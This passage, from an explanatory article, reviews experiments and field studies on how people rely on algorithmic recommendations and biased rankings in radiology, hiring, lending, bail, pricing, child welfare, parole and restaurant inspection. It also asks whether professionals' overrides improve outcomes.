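| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists agreed with about 80% of the right suggestions and gave a wrong answer about 80% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. They followed at most 80% of the wrong suggestions, because some of their errors may have been other wrong categories. Still, these figures are close to what we would expect if they could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The most experienced radiologists did tell them apart, and followed at most 55% of the wrong suggestions.

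The first ten correct suggestions gave all the radiologists a reason to trust the AI, and an AI that is wrong 12 times in 40 may be less accurate than a product in actual use. The results therefore show how radiologists respond to errors, but not how often a real product would mislead them.

Experience doesn't always stop people from over-relying on technology, either. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes conflicting evidence, drawing on a review by Goddard and colleagues. Clinicians who are confident in their own decisions rely less on technology, but familiarity with a system can lead them to doubt their instincts and accept its errors.

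Even reasonable reliance on a ranking does not correct it. The doctor who accepts the program's answer for all 100 patients has made the best decision available to her, but she has corrected none of the 20 cases in which she was right and the program was wrong. A good record is an even weaker reason to follow a misaligned ranking if the record measures success at a goal the user doesn't share.

### Judging an algorithm's accuracy

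People need some idea of how accurate an algorithm is to rely on it to the right degree. Green and Chen tested this with 1,156 people who predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, and 732 who predicted whether borrowers would default. Each person read 40 profiles and estimated the risk for each, from 0% to 100%. The researchers scored each prediction as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise, and paid people according to their scores.

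They randomly assigned participants to different arrangements. The table shows the average scores for four of these and for the algorithm alone:

| Arrangement | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Person sees the algorithm's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Person predicts first, then sees it and revises | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Person sees it, then learns each outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
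| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The algorithm usually made people more accurate, but in every arrangement they would have done better by copying it. People also tended to score higher in arrangements where they matched its predictions more often. So on average, people in this experiment relied on the algorithm too little.

Participants also could not tell how accurate the algorithm was. Each person saw a different set of 40 cases, so the algorithm was more accurate for some people than for others. Participants' ratings of its accuracy never rose with its actual accuracy, and in three of the ten combinations of arrangement and task they fell as it improved. Participants' confidence in their own decisions was not associated with better performance either.

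Green and Chen then looked at individual predictions. In only one of the ten combinations did people rely more on the algorithm when its prediction scored better. In three, they relied on it less, and in six there was no clear relationship.

This last test was very hard to pass. If an algorithm correctly gives each defendant in a group a 30% risk of breaking the terms of their release, about 30 in 100 will break them. The same prediction scores 0.51 for those 30 and 0.91 for the rest, and nobody could have known beforehand who would be in which group. Most participants also never saw outcomes they could learn from. Green and Chen's participants were members of the public, and a judge or loan officer might do better. But a judge also has to decide before the outcome is known, so she faces much the same difficulty.

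The influence measure also showed a racial bias that average accuracy would hide. Participants could see each defendant's race, though the algorithm did not use it. When people saw a prediction from the algorithm that was higher than the typical unaided prediction, its influence was 0.50 for black defendants, which means they gave it as much weight as their own judgement, but only 0.12 for white defendants.

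### Algorithm aversion

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject advice that would have helped them. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) named this *algorithm aversion*. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make errors became less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. Green and Chen, summarizing earlier research, also report that people tolerate fewer errors from algorithms than from other people.

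One of Green and Chen's results looks similar. Among people who learned the outcome after each prediction about a defendant, 43% matched the algorithm on the first case, but only 26% did on average afterwards. Green and Chen explain this differently. Each defendant either had or had not broken the terms of release, so many participants began to answer as if only 0% and 100% were sensible predictions. They moved away from the algorithm because they misunderstood what a good prediction looks like, not necessarily because they disliked its mistakes.

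Aversion is most likely when people see an algorithm's errors clearly and must decide whether to use it at all, whereas automation bias is more likely when the algorithm is usually right, its errors are hard to see, and people have other work to do besides checking it. Many ranked lists meet the conditions for automation bias. A recruiter may notice when a top-ranked applicant does badly in an interview, but she will rarely learn how an applicant she never interviewed would have done.

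A person can distrust an aid in general and still follow its mistakes. Skitka's participants estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, but they still obeyed most of the wrong ones.

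## Do reviewers notice when a ranking pursues the wrong goal?

Skitka's students could catch a wrong instruction by looking at a gauge. A misaligned ranking is harder to catch, because every fact about the options can be correct. Hiring and lending are useful settings for testing whether reviewers notice, because researchers can build a preference for one group into the recommendations and count how often people then choose members of that group.

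### Choosing between equally good applicants

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations, eight well paid, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and eight badly paid, such as housekeeper and usher. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the applicants were white and two came from one other group (black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention.

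ChatGPT-4o wrote the work histories, and 40 other people rated their quality. For each occupation, the researchers kept the four with the most similar ratings, then added names and club memberships that indicated race. Someone judging only the work histories therefore had almost no reason to prefer either racial group. But choosing three of the four qualified applicants meant taking two from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two.

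Participants screened one set of CVs without AI, then three more with simulated AI recommendations, shown as green ticks and red crosses. The recommendations were neutral for one set, moderately biased for another and severely biased for the third, in random order. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers set the moderate bias to the average rate at which three language models from 2023 and 2024 favoured white applicants when run on the CVs. They also tested the reverse of each bias. They didn't mention bias to participants, saying only that they were studying whether AI tools save time and make the same decisions as people.

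The table shows how often white applicants were the favoured group:

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: participants | Badly paid jobs: AI | Badly paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for white applicants | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
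| Severe bias for white applicants | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants' choices did not differ significantly between having no AI and having a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased, their selection rates did not differ significantly from the AI's. When it was severely biased, their rates were clearly less biased than the AI's, but still close to them.

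The 90% figure is the share of interview lists on which white applicants took two of the three places, not the share of chosen applicants who were white. Someone who followed every recommendation from the severely biased AI still had to pick one person it had rejected. In the well-paid jobs, white applicants' share of interview places rose from about 50% without AI to about 63%, and the task allowed at most 67%.

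The gap between 90% and 100% also doesn't show that some participants noticed the bias, because the result would have been the same if about a fifth of them had ignored the ticks and favoured each group equally often. Some participants were certainly careless, since they picked the unqualified applicant in 345 of 2,300 trials. The researchers excluded those trials and 429 others affected by an error in the recommendations.

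Because the applicants were about equally good, following the AI barely lowered the quality of those selected, so an employer who cares only about competence would have had little to correct. An employer who also wants to treat racial groups equally would have needed participants to correct the AI's bias, and they corrected little of it. The experiment doesn't show that people would pass over a better applicant to follow a biased AI. But recruiters often have to choose between applicants of similar quality, and an AI that leads them to favor the same group in most of those cases can have a large effect overall.

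### What participants thought of the advice

Afterwards, about half the participants said the recommendations were moderately important to their decisions, and about half rated the quality of the recommendations as good. Those who thought less of the advice often followed it anyway. When the AI severely favoured non-white applicants for well-paid jobs, participants who rated its quality as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white applicants than they were without AI.

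People who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when a severe bias matched American stereotypes, favouring white applicants for well-paid jobs and other applicants for low-paid ones. When the bias went against those stereotypes, their choices changed by 49.3%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar bias more easily. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed a bias.

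This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not ask whether participants had noticed any bias. They rated the advice after making their choices, so someone who had rejected the AI's picks might then call the advice unimportant. Others might have welcomed a push towards, say, black sales engineers, and thought the decision was their own. The analysis was also exploratory.

Hiring experience, knowledge of AI in recruitment, and scores on a test of unconscious racial associations did not help predict how people responded. However, taking the test before screening seemed to make their choices less stereotypical.

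### When people know about the bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which participants did know. In the summer of 2023, it recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The professionals chose between candidates from a pool of 528 members of the public, who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, the candidates added sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to repay.

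Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants, seeing each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Human resources staff chose whom to hire to solve sums, and bankers chose whom to lend to. Their pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved or, for the bankers, how much that applicant had repaid.

About a third of the professionals had no AI, another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had one that used both. The second AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned its users that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic. The AI also graded every characteristic of every applicant, so users could see a plus beside "Male" and a minus beside "Female" on the screen where they made their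 choice.

The warning made no detectable difference to how much people relied on the AI. On average, professionals who knew their AI discriminated also rated it as fair as those who knew theirs did not. Reliance was low in both groups. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, report that people picked the applicant the AI graded higher only about 55% of the time, even when it put them two grades apart.

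Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not reduce the nationality bias. With the discriminatory AI, the professionals favoured men over women and discriminated against Italians.

Before making choices, the professionals had also stated which kinds of applicant they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered to them. Only 17% called gender irrelevant, and Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences predicted their choices about equally strongly whether they had the fair AI, the discriminatory AI or no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign that people treated the fair AI's grades as a neutral starting point and then discriminated more precisely, which the researchers had worried might happen.

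### Whose objective?

The professionals' pay gives another way to judge their corrections. The table compares the applicants they chose with those the AI recommended, in points repaid for lending and sums solved for hiring:

| Task and AI | Chosen applicants | AI's recommended applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, discriminatory AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 | – |
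| Hiring, discriminatory AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 | – |

Professionals with either AI would have earned more, on average, by copying its advice. If their objective was pay, their corrections widened the gap. The discriminatory AI also gave more profitable advice than the fair one, so the experiment rewarded people for accepting discrimination. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because the models were trained on the same 528 people they later graded and might do worse with new applicants.

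A professional who wanted only to earn more should have followed the discriminatory AI, while one who wanted to treat men and women equally should have rejected its advice whenever gender changed the recommendation. As a group, the professionals did neither. They earned less than they would have by following the AI, and they showed a bias against women that they had not shown without it.

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals, who generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. So when a ranking conflicts with a reviewer's values but still serves the organisation's aims, the reviewer may notice the conflict and decide that correcting it isn't their job.

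### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Wilson and colleagues conclude that biased recommendations limit people's autonomy, while Gaudeul and colleagues find that people's own preferences count as much with an AI as without one. The experiments measured different things, so these conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

Suppose one manager chooses a woman over a man 60% of the time, and another 40% of the time. An AI that favours men lowers both figures by ten points, to 50% and 30%. The managers still differ by 20 points, so their preferences matter as much as before, but both now choose fewer women. Wilson's experiment measured the shift in people's choices, while the Joint Research Centre's finding about preferences concerns the difference between people.

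Wilson's participants also had weaker preferences to begin with. Without AI, they favoured white applicants about as often as the other applicants. The researchers did not ask which group each person preferred, and many of their questions about racial beliefs were about how society views each group. The results therefore show that an AI can make people favour a group when they had little reason to do so, but not that it overrides an existing preference.

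The strength of the AI's influence also differed. In well-paid jobs, severe bias raised the rate of favouring white applicants by about 41 points, while a two-grade lead in the European experiment moved choices only about five points from an even split. Several differences between the experiments might explain this:

- Wilson's participants came from an online panel, and the Europeans were professionals. But hiring experience made no clear difference among Wilson's participants, although many had only a little.
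- Wilson paid a fixed fee, and the Europeans earned more for choosing better applicants. This should have made the Europeans follow the AI more, if they had known how good its advice was.
- Only the Europeans received a warning about bias. This cannot explain why they relied just as little on the fair AI.
- Wilson's applicants were nearly equal and had whole CVs to read in a short time. The European applicants differed in a few simple characteristics, about which the professionals had already stated their preferences.

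The last difference seems the most likely explanation. A person who can barely separate two applicants has little reason to disagree with a green tick, whereas a banker who cares about income can see at once that the AI's top choice earns less. But the experiments differed in all these ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference mattered.

### Giving reviewers a fairer ranking

If reviewers do not correct a biased order, an employer could change it before they see it. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested this in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* with 1,079 online workers who acted as employers. The candidates came from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Each participant saw three one-page lists, each with seven men and three women, and picked four candidates from each list in order of preference.

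Some participants saw TaskRabbit's order, in which most of the women were in the bottom half. Others saw a random order or one produced by a "fair" algorithm, which put the women second, fourth and sixth. The table shows what percentage of the chosen candidates were women:

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit | First choice: random | First choice: fair | All four: TaskRabbit | All four: random | All four: fair |
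|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

The fair order brought women's share of first choices close to their 30% share of the list. Random order achieved about half of that gain in event staffing and more than half in the other two jobs, so much of the improvement came from removing TaskRabbit's order. The effect on all four choices was smaller, because an employer who picks four people out of ten will often reach the women anyway.

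The benefit also depended on the candidates' records. For moving jobs, the fair order raised women's share of the four choices from 11.9% to 21.6% when their records resembled the men's. When the men had completed far more tasks, women's share rose only from 16.5% to 18.4%. When the genders were swapped, so that three men had the weaker records, the fair order raised the men's share from 15.3% to 23.3%. This suggests that employers were more willing to accept a man than a woman with a weak record for a moving job, although this comparison was exploratory.

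Sühr and colleagues read 100 of the participants' longer comments and found that about 12% described deliberate efforts to balance men and women. Most participants, between 59% and 67% depending on the job, said they had not considered gender. Even if that was true, they may have passed on the ranking's bias, since a person who ignores gender but trusts the ranking will choose fewer women whenever it places women lower.

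### Why one ranking rarely reveals its goal

One of the TaskRabbit lists shows how little a reviewer can infer from a single ranking. A woman with 141 completed tasks and perfect scores for reviews and reliability is seventh, while a man with 64 tasks and the same scores is third. An employer who compared these two might suspect a bias against women. But another woman, with 41 tasks, is fourth, just above a man with 158, and both also have perfect scores. Comparing these two would suggest the opposite bias. TaskRabbit's algorithm may have used information that the employer can't see, which could explain both cases.

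Even the severe bias in Wilson's experiment could look like chance in a single case. The AI recommended two of the four qualified applicants, both from the same group, but an AI that picked two of the four at random would do the same a third of the time.

A recruiter would need to see many lists to detect a moderate bias reliably. Suppose that all the applicants are equally qualified, so an unbiased AI favours white applicants on half its lists, while a biased one does so on 73.7%, the moderate rate for well-paid jobs. A recruiter who starts out thinking the AI is as likely to be biased as unbiased should put the chance of bias at only 60% after one list that favours white applicants. On ten lists, the biased AI would favour them about seven times, but an unbiased AI would have a 17% chance of doing so at least seven times. On 100 lists, the biased AI would favour them about 74 times, and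 an unbiased one would have about a one-in-a-million chance of doing so at least that often.

Wilson's participants saw each level of bias only once, so they couldn't have found the moderate bias this way. The researchers estimated it by comparing CVs with job descriptions 3.9 million times. They also gave the same work history different names, which produced 16,384 CVs from 64 histories. The language models significantly favoured white names over black names in 44 of 48 tests. A recruiter sees each applicant under one name and never learns where the same CV would have ranked under another. Real applicants also differ in their qualifications, so even a long series of lists is harder to interpret than in the calculation.

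An employer that records the AI's recommendations and its staff's decisions can find a pattern more easily than any single recruiter. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends continuously monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Independent researchers rarely have such records. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of Wilson's study, says in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* that getting access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" because it is sensitive.

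A pattern can show that a ranking favours one group without showing why. Developers trained the Joint Research Centre's discriminatory AI to predict sums and repayments, and it favoured men because using gender helped it fit their data. A company that wanted to hire more men could produce a similar pattern. To tell the two cases apart, an employer would need to know what the developers trained the system to predict.

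## Do professionals' overrides improve the outcome?

Some courts, companies and public agencies record what happens after their professionals override an algorithm. Researchers can use these records to compare the professionals' decisions with what the algorithm would have done. The algorithms in the studies below all predate 2025. Most are statistical scores calculated from administrative records, and none is a language model.

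### Bail

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges decided which defendants could go free until trial. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime.

A score estimated this risk by adding up points for facts such as prior convictions, pending charges and age at first arrest, then placed each defendant at one of six levels. The algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants at the highest level of risk for a new crime. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

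Some judges may override a recommendation because they are more lenient than the algorithm's designers, even if they agree with it about who is riskiest. To set leniency aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, the comparison was with the 80 who had the lowest scores. The measure is

Δ = M_judge − M_algorithm,

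where each M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. Δ is zero for a judge who follows the algorithm's order but draws the line in a different place. It is positive for one who is worse than the algorithm at choosing whom to release.

Court records give M_judge but not M_algorithm, because the judge detained some of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released.

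The researchers filled this gap by comparing judges. The court's rota assigned judges almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. If a judge released nearly everyone below a given score, the misconduct rate among those released would approximate the rate for the whole group, including the kinds of people whom stricter judges detain. Where no judge released them all, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among those released, then fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this at different score cut-offs to estimate M_algorithm for every judge.

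On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, to about 16%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They kept the 90% figure in their 2025 article in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

About 15% of defendants would commit misconduct if released, and the judges detained 17%, so a judge with perfect foresight could have prevented all the misconduct without detaining more people. The judges as a group widened the gap to that unattainable ideal by about 18%.

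They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the 90% estimate.

Both figures depend on extending the lines. Without any assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious method extends each line only as far as the most lenient judge, then assumes the best or worst case for the few remaining defendants. With this method, the share is still at least 87%.

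### What set the better judges apart

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues split them into two groups. The low-skill group contains judges with at least a 90% estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm. The high-skill group contains everyone else, probably including some judges who don't beat the algorithm. As a whole, the high-skill group reduced misconduct by 1.5 percentage points, while the low-skill group raised it by 3.5 points.

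The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar criminal records. The difference seems to come from how they used *private information*, meaning facts the decision-maker has and the algorithm lacks. The judges had a written report that included the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charges and sometimes a court officer's concerns, none of which was used in the score. They usually decided from this report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

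The researchers tested this explanation by modeling each group's decisions using only the facts used in the score. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the original algorithm. The high-skill judges themselves did better than their model, so whatever else they considered was helping them, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people about whom the court officer had noted an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing in which a different defendant was accused of a serious violent crime committed while on release, low-skill judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points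 over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rates barely changed.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, high-skill judges gave less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. They also required drug or alcohol treatment and supervision more often, while low-skill judges relied more on cash bail. Some of the high-skill judges' advantage may therefore come from the conditions they set, since treatment could reduce misconduct even if a judge were no better at predicting it.

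Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges were in the high-skill group, although former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. Past results were more informative. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half of their cases was, on average, about 0.7 points above it in the second half.

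### Hiring

Company records can show how recruits turned out, unlike the laboratory hiring experiments in the previous section. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test, which predates current AI systems, produced a recommendation about each applicant that managers could overrule.

The firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. An early version of *Discretion in Hiring* reports that people hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, a trade-press account, reports a data set of 300,000 hires.

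Hoffman and colleagues looked at how often managers overruled the test when they had similar applicants to choose from. Those who did so more often ended up with worse hires on average. If managers had mostly overruled the test because they knew something useful about an applicant, more overrides should have led to better hires. The researchers conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they have better information.

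The result compares managers, so it doesn't show that every exception was an error. A manager who makes ten exceptions may be right about four of them and still have worse hires than a colleague who makes none. Tenure is also a narrow measure of quality. An employee who stays for two years isn't necessarily better than someone who does excellent work for one year, and a manager may have hired the second person because they expected excellent work.

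### Pricing

An experiment can avoid the problem of unseen outcomes by blocking some overrides at random. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer where three of the four authors worked.

Zalando's system forecasts demand for each product at 15 possible discounts, then chooses the discounts that should maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Managers can override the system with a lower price. They know about fashion trends that the data may not show yet, but they set the same discount in every country, while the system sets one for each. Managers overrode about 7% of daily prices, and those prices accounted for about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

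The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk to the business, it included only overrides that the company expected to do badly, based on the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. Blocking these overrides raised profits, and the gain was larger for overrides with worse predicted results.

This is weak evidence about a typical override, because the researchers had selected unpromising ones. The second experiment covered 650,000 products from the whole range in eight countries, and blocked overrides regardless of their expected quality. Blocking them all reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. Overrides that the company expected to do well increased profits. Blocking the ones it expected to do badly again seemed to raise profits, but this time the effect was not statistically significant, probably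 because the group was smaller.

On average, Zalando's managers did better than most of the bail judges. Their overrides raised revenue without clearly reducing profit. Some of that increase is unsurprising, because managers can only lower prices and a lower price usually sells more. The average also combines good and bad overrides that partly cancel out, and the company could have told many of them apart in advance using its own data.

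### Child welfare

The best-known evidence that overrides improve outcomes comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing a risk score to the staff who answer its child-welfare hotline and decide whether to investigate, or "screen in", each report of abuse or neglect. Two statistical models, trained on cases from 2010 to 2014, predicted whether a child would be removed from home and whether someone would report the family again. The worker saw a single score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the case became a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

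After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries were returning zeros instead of a family's history, so workers had been seeing some wrong scores. Most were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared workers' decisions with both the scores shown and the corrected ones, using cases up to December 2017.

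The workers used the tool. They screened in about 45% of cases both before and after the launch, but the cases they chose matched the scores more closely afterwards. Among cases where the correct score would have made screening in mandatory, the screen-in rate rose from 58% to 71%.

They also departed from the tool more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all the cases it marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it marked by mistake. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have been mandatory at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

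Workers were less successful when the displayed score was too high. They held back noticeably more often only in the highest range of scores.

The call workers had information that the faulty score lacked. They had heard the caller describe the situation, and they could look up the family's history in the county's data system, which still held the correct records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The screen showed the score without an explanation, which De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest may have encouraged workers to keep reading the records. If the screen had listed the faulty inputs, workers might have noticed the mistake, or they might have trusted the list and stopped looking.

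The workers may not have realised that the displayed score was wrong. A worker who finds three earlier investigations in the file will worry about the child whatever score is on the screen. Those investigations also raise the correct score, so the worker's decisions will match it better than they match the faulty one.

These results show that workers could undo a data fault, which is a lower standard than the bail study applied. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the corrected score as the right answer in most of their analysis, so a worker who moves from the faulty score towards it has restored the algorithm's intended order but has not necessarily improved on it.

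After an investigation, a social worker decides whether the family should receive services. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. So the extra investigations seem to have found families who needed help, although nobody knows how many such families were among the cases that workers dropped.

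The bail judges also had information that their score lacked, and most of them used it badly. The call workers, by contrast, had the facts that their score should have contained. In Donahue and colleagues' model, a person can help when their mistakes differ from the algorithm's. A fault in one computer system gives that advantage to a person reading another system. An ordinary prediction error gives a much smaller advantage, because the worker can't see the future either.

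### Parole

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a second favourable study, examines parole officers' decisions in Georgia about people released from prison between 2013 and 2015. Powell worked for the state department that supervised the people released. The recommended level of supervision, one of three, depended on a risk score from 1 to 10 based on factors such as criminal history and age. Among 8,352 cases near the borders between levels, officers overrode about 26% of the recommendations, choosing stricter supervision in 1,254 cases and lighter supervision in 941.

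Assamidanov and Powell used the random assignment of officers to parolees and found that stricter overrides reduced arrests over the next three years. Lighter overrides had no significant effect, which suggests that officers could use them to save staff time without much harm.

But an override in this setting changes how the parolee is treated, and closer supervision might reduce arrests for almost anyone. Fewer arrests would show that the officers judged well only if the parolees they picked benefited more than others with the same score would have.

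### Did the overrides serve another goal?

All these studies evaluate overrides mainly by one or two outcomes, such as misconduct, length of employment or profit, but a professional may have good reasons to care about something else. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that call workers must also consider staffing and recent investigations of the same family, so a worker can trust a risk score and still reasonably decide against an investigation.

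Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) addressed this objection in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, a study of restaurant inspections. An earlier draft of the paper, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, describes the pilot in detail. In February and March 2016, a large American city gave its health inspectors lists of restaurants to visit. Each list mixed restaurants prioritized by the inspector with restaurants prioritized by two algorithms, in random order. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations. The other was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it also used data from the review site Yelp. The city told inspectors that it had used data to add restaurants to their lists, but did not mention algorithms.

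The table shows what happened to restaurants in the top 20 of each ranking. Violations carry one, two or five points, depending on severity. The averages cover only restaurants that inspectors visited.

| Who ranked it highly | Share that inspectors visited | Average violation points found | Average days since last inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 58% | 6.8 | 181 |
| Past-violations average | 29% | 11.7 | 165 |
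| Random forest | 27% | 11.8 | 153 |

Inspectors visited their own choices about twice as often as the algorithms' choices, but found fewer problems there. When asked why they overrode the algorithms, they most often said that the algorithms ignored distance, which mattered because the city wanted inspectors to avoid long journeys. However, Glaeser and colleagues found that the nearest unvisited restaurant on an algorithm's list was often closer than the one the inspector visited next.

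The researchers tested other possible goals in the same way. The restaurants inspectors chose were slightly more overdue for a visit than those the algorithms chose, but the difference was not statistically significant. The algorithms' choices had slightly more violations at every level of seriousness, so inspectors were not prioritising the worst hazards. Inspectors also did not favour popular restaurants, where a hazard could harm more people.

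Inspectors may instead have been following their own rules of thumb. They tended to pick older businesses, apparently because they believed these had more violations. The businesses they picked had been open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 3.2 and 1.7 years for those picked by the two algorithms.

The published article is slightly less critical of the overrides than the draft. Kim and colleagues write that inspectors overrode the algorithms partly to consider the organisation's other objectives, but did not improve outcomes by doing so. The pilot was also small and could have missed modest benefits, since inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists. The unvisited restaurants may have been cleaner than the visited ones.

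Managers in other cities still saw value in inspectors' judgement. One told the researchers that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections as the season approaches, because they get busier and fall behind on hygiene. An algorithm based on past violations would not take the baseball schedule into account.

Angelova and colleagues ran two kinds of test on the bail judges' decisions. First, they changed how they measured misconduct. A judge who cares mainly about violence might release people who miss court dates but commit no serious crimes, and would score badly if missed court dates and serious crimes counted equally. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes.

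Second, they divided defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and repeated the comparison within each group. If a judge deliberately releases more young people, accepting a higher risk, her overall misconduct rate will be higher, but she could still be good at choosing whom to release within each age group. In every group, at least 74% of judges still did worse.

Racial fairness did not explain the results either. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release rates than the algorithm among defendants with the same risk of misconduct. These judges tended to be more accurate, so most of the others were not giving up accuracy to be fairer.

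### What remains unresolved

These tests can rule out only goals that someone recorded. If a judge releases a man because he is caring for a sick parent, and the data don't mention the parent, his release looks like a random error. Dividing defendants by age or education won't reveal the reason, because whether a defendant has a sick parent to care for varies within each group. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law forbids judges to release someone for this reason alone, so the researchers can still say that most judges fell short of their legal duty, but they can't be sure that every shortfall came from a poor prediction.

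Professionals may also pursue goals of their own that the organisation doesn't share. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* notes that hiring managers may have preferences that don't fit the firm's interests. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The approaching election is unlikely to have changed what the judges knew about defendants, but it probably made releasing someone who then committed a crime more politically damaging.

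*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research on bail in Kentucky in which adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions even though the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. A judge who follows official advice may expect less blame if a release goes wrong, so agreeing with an algorithm can serve a private goal just as overriding it can.

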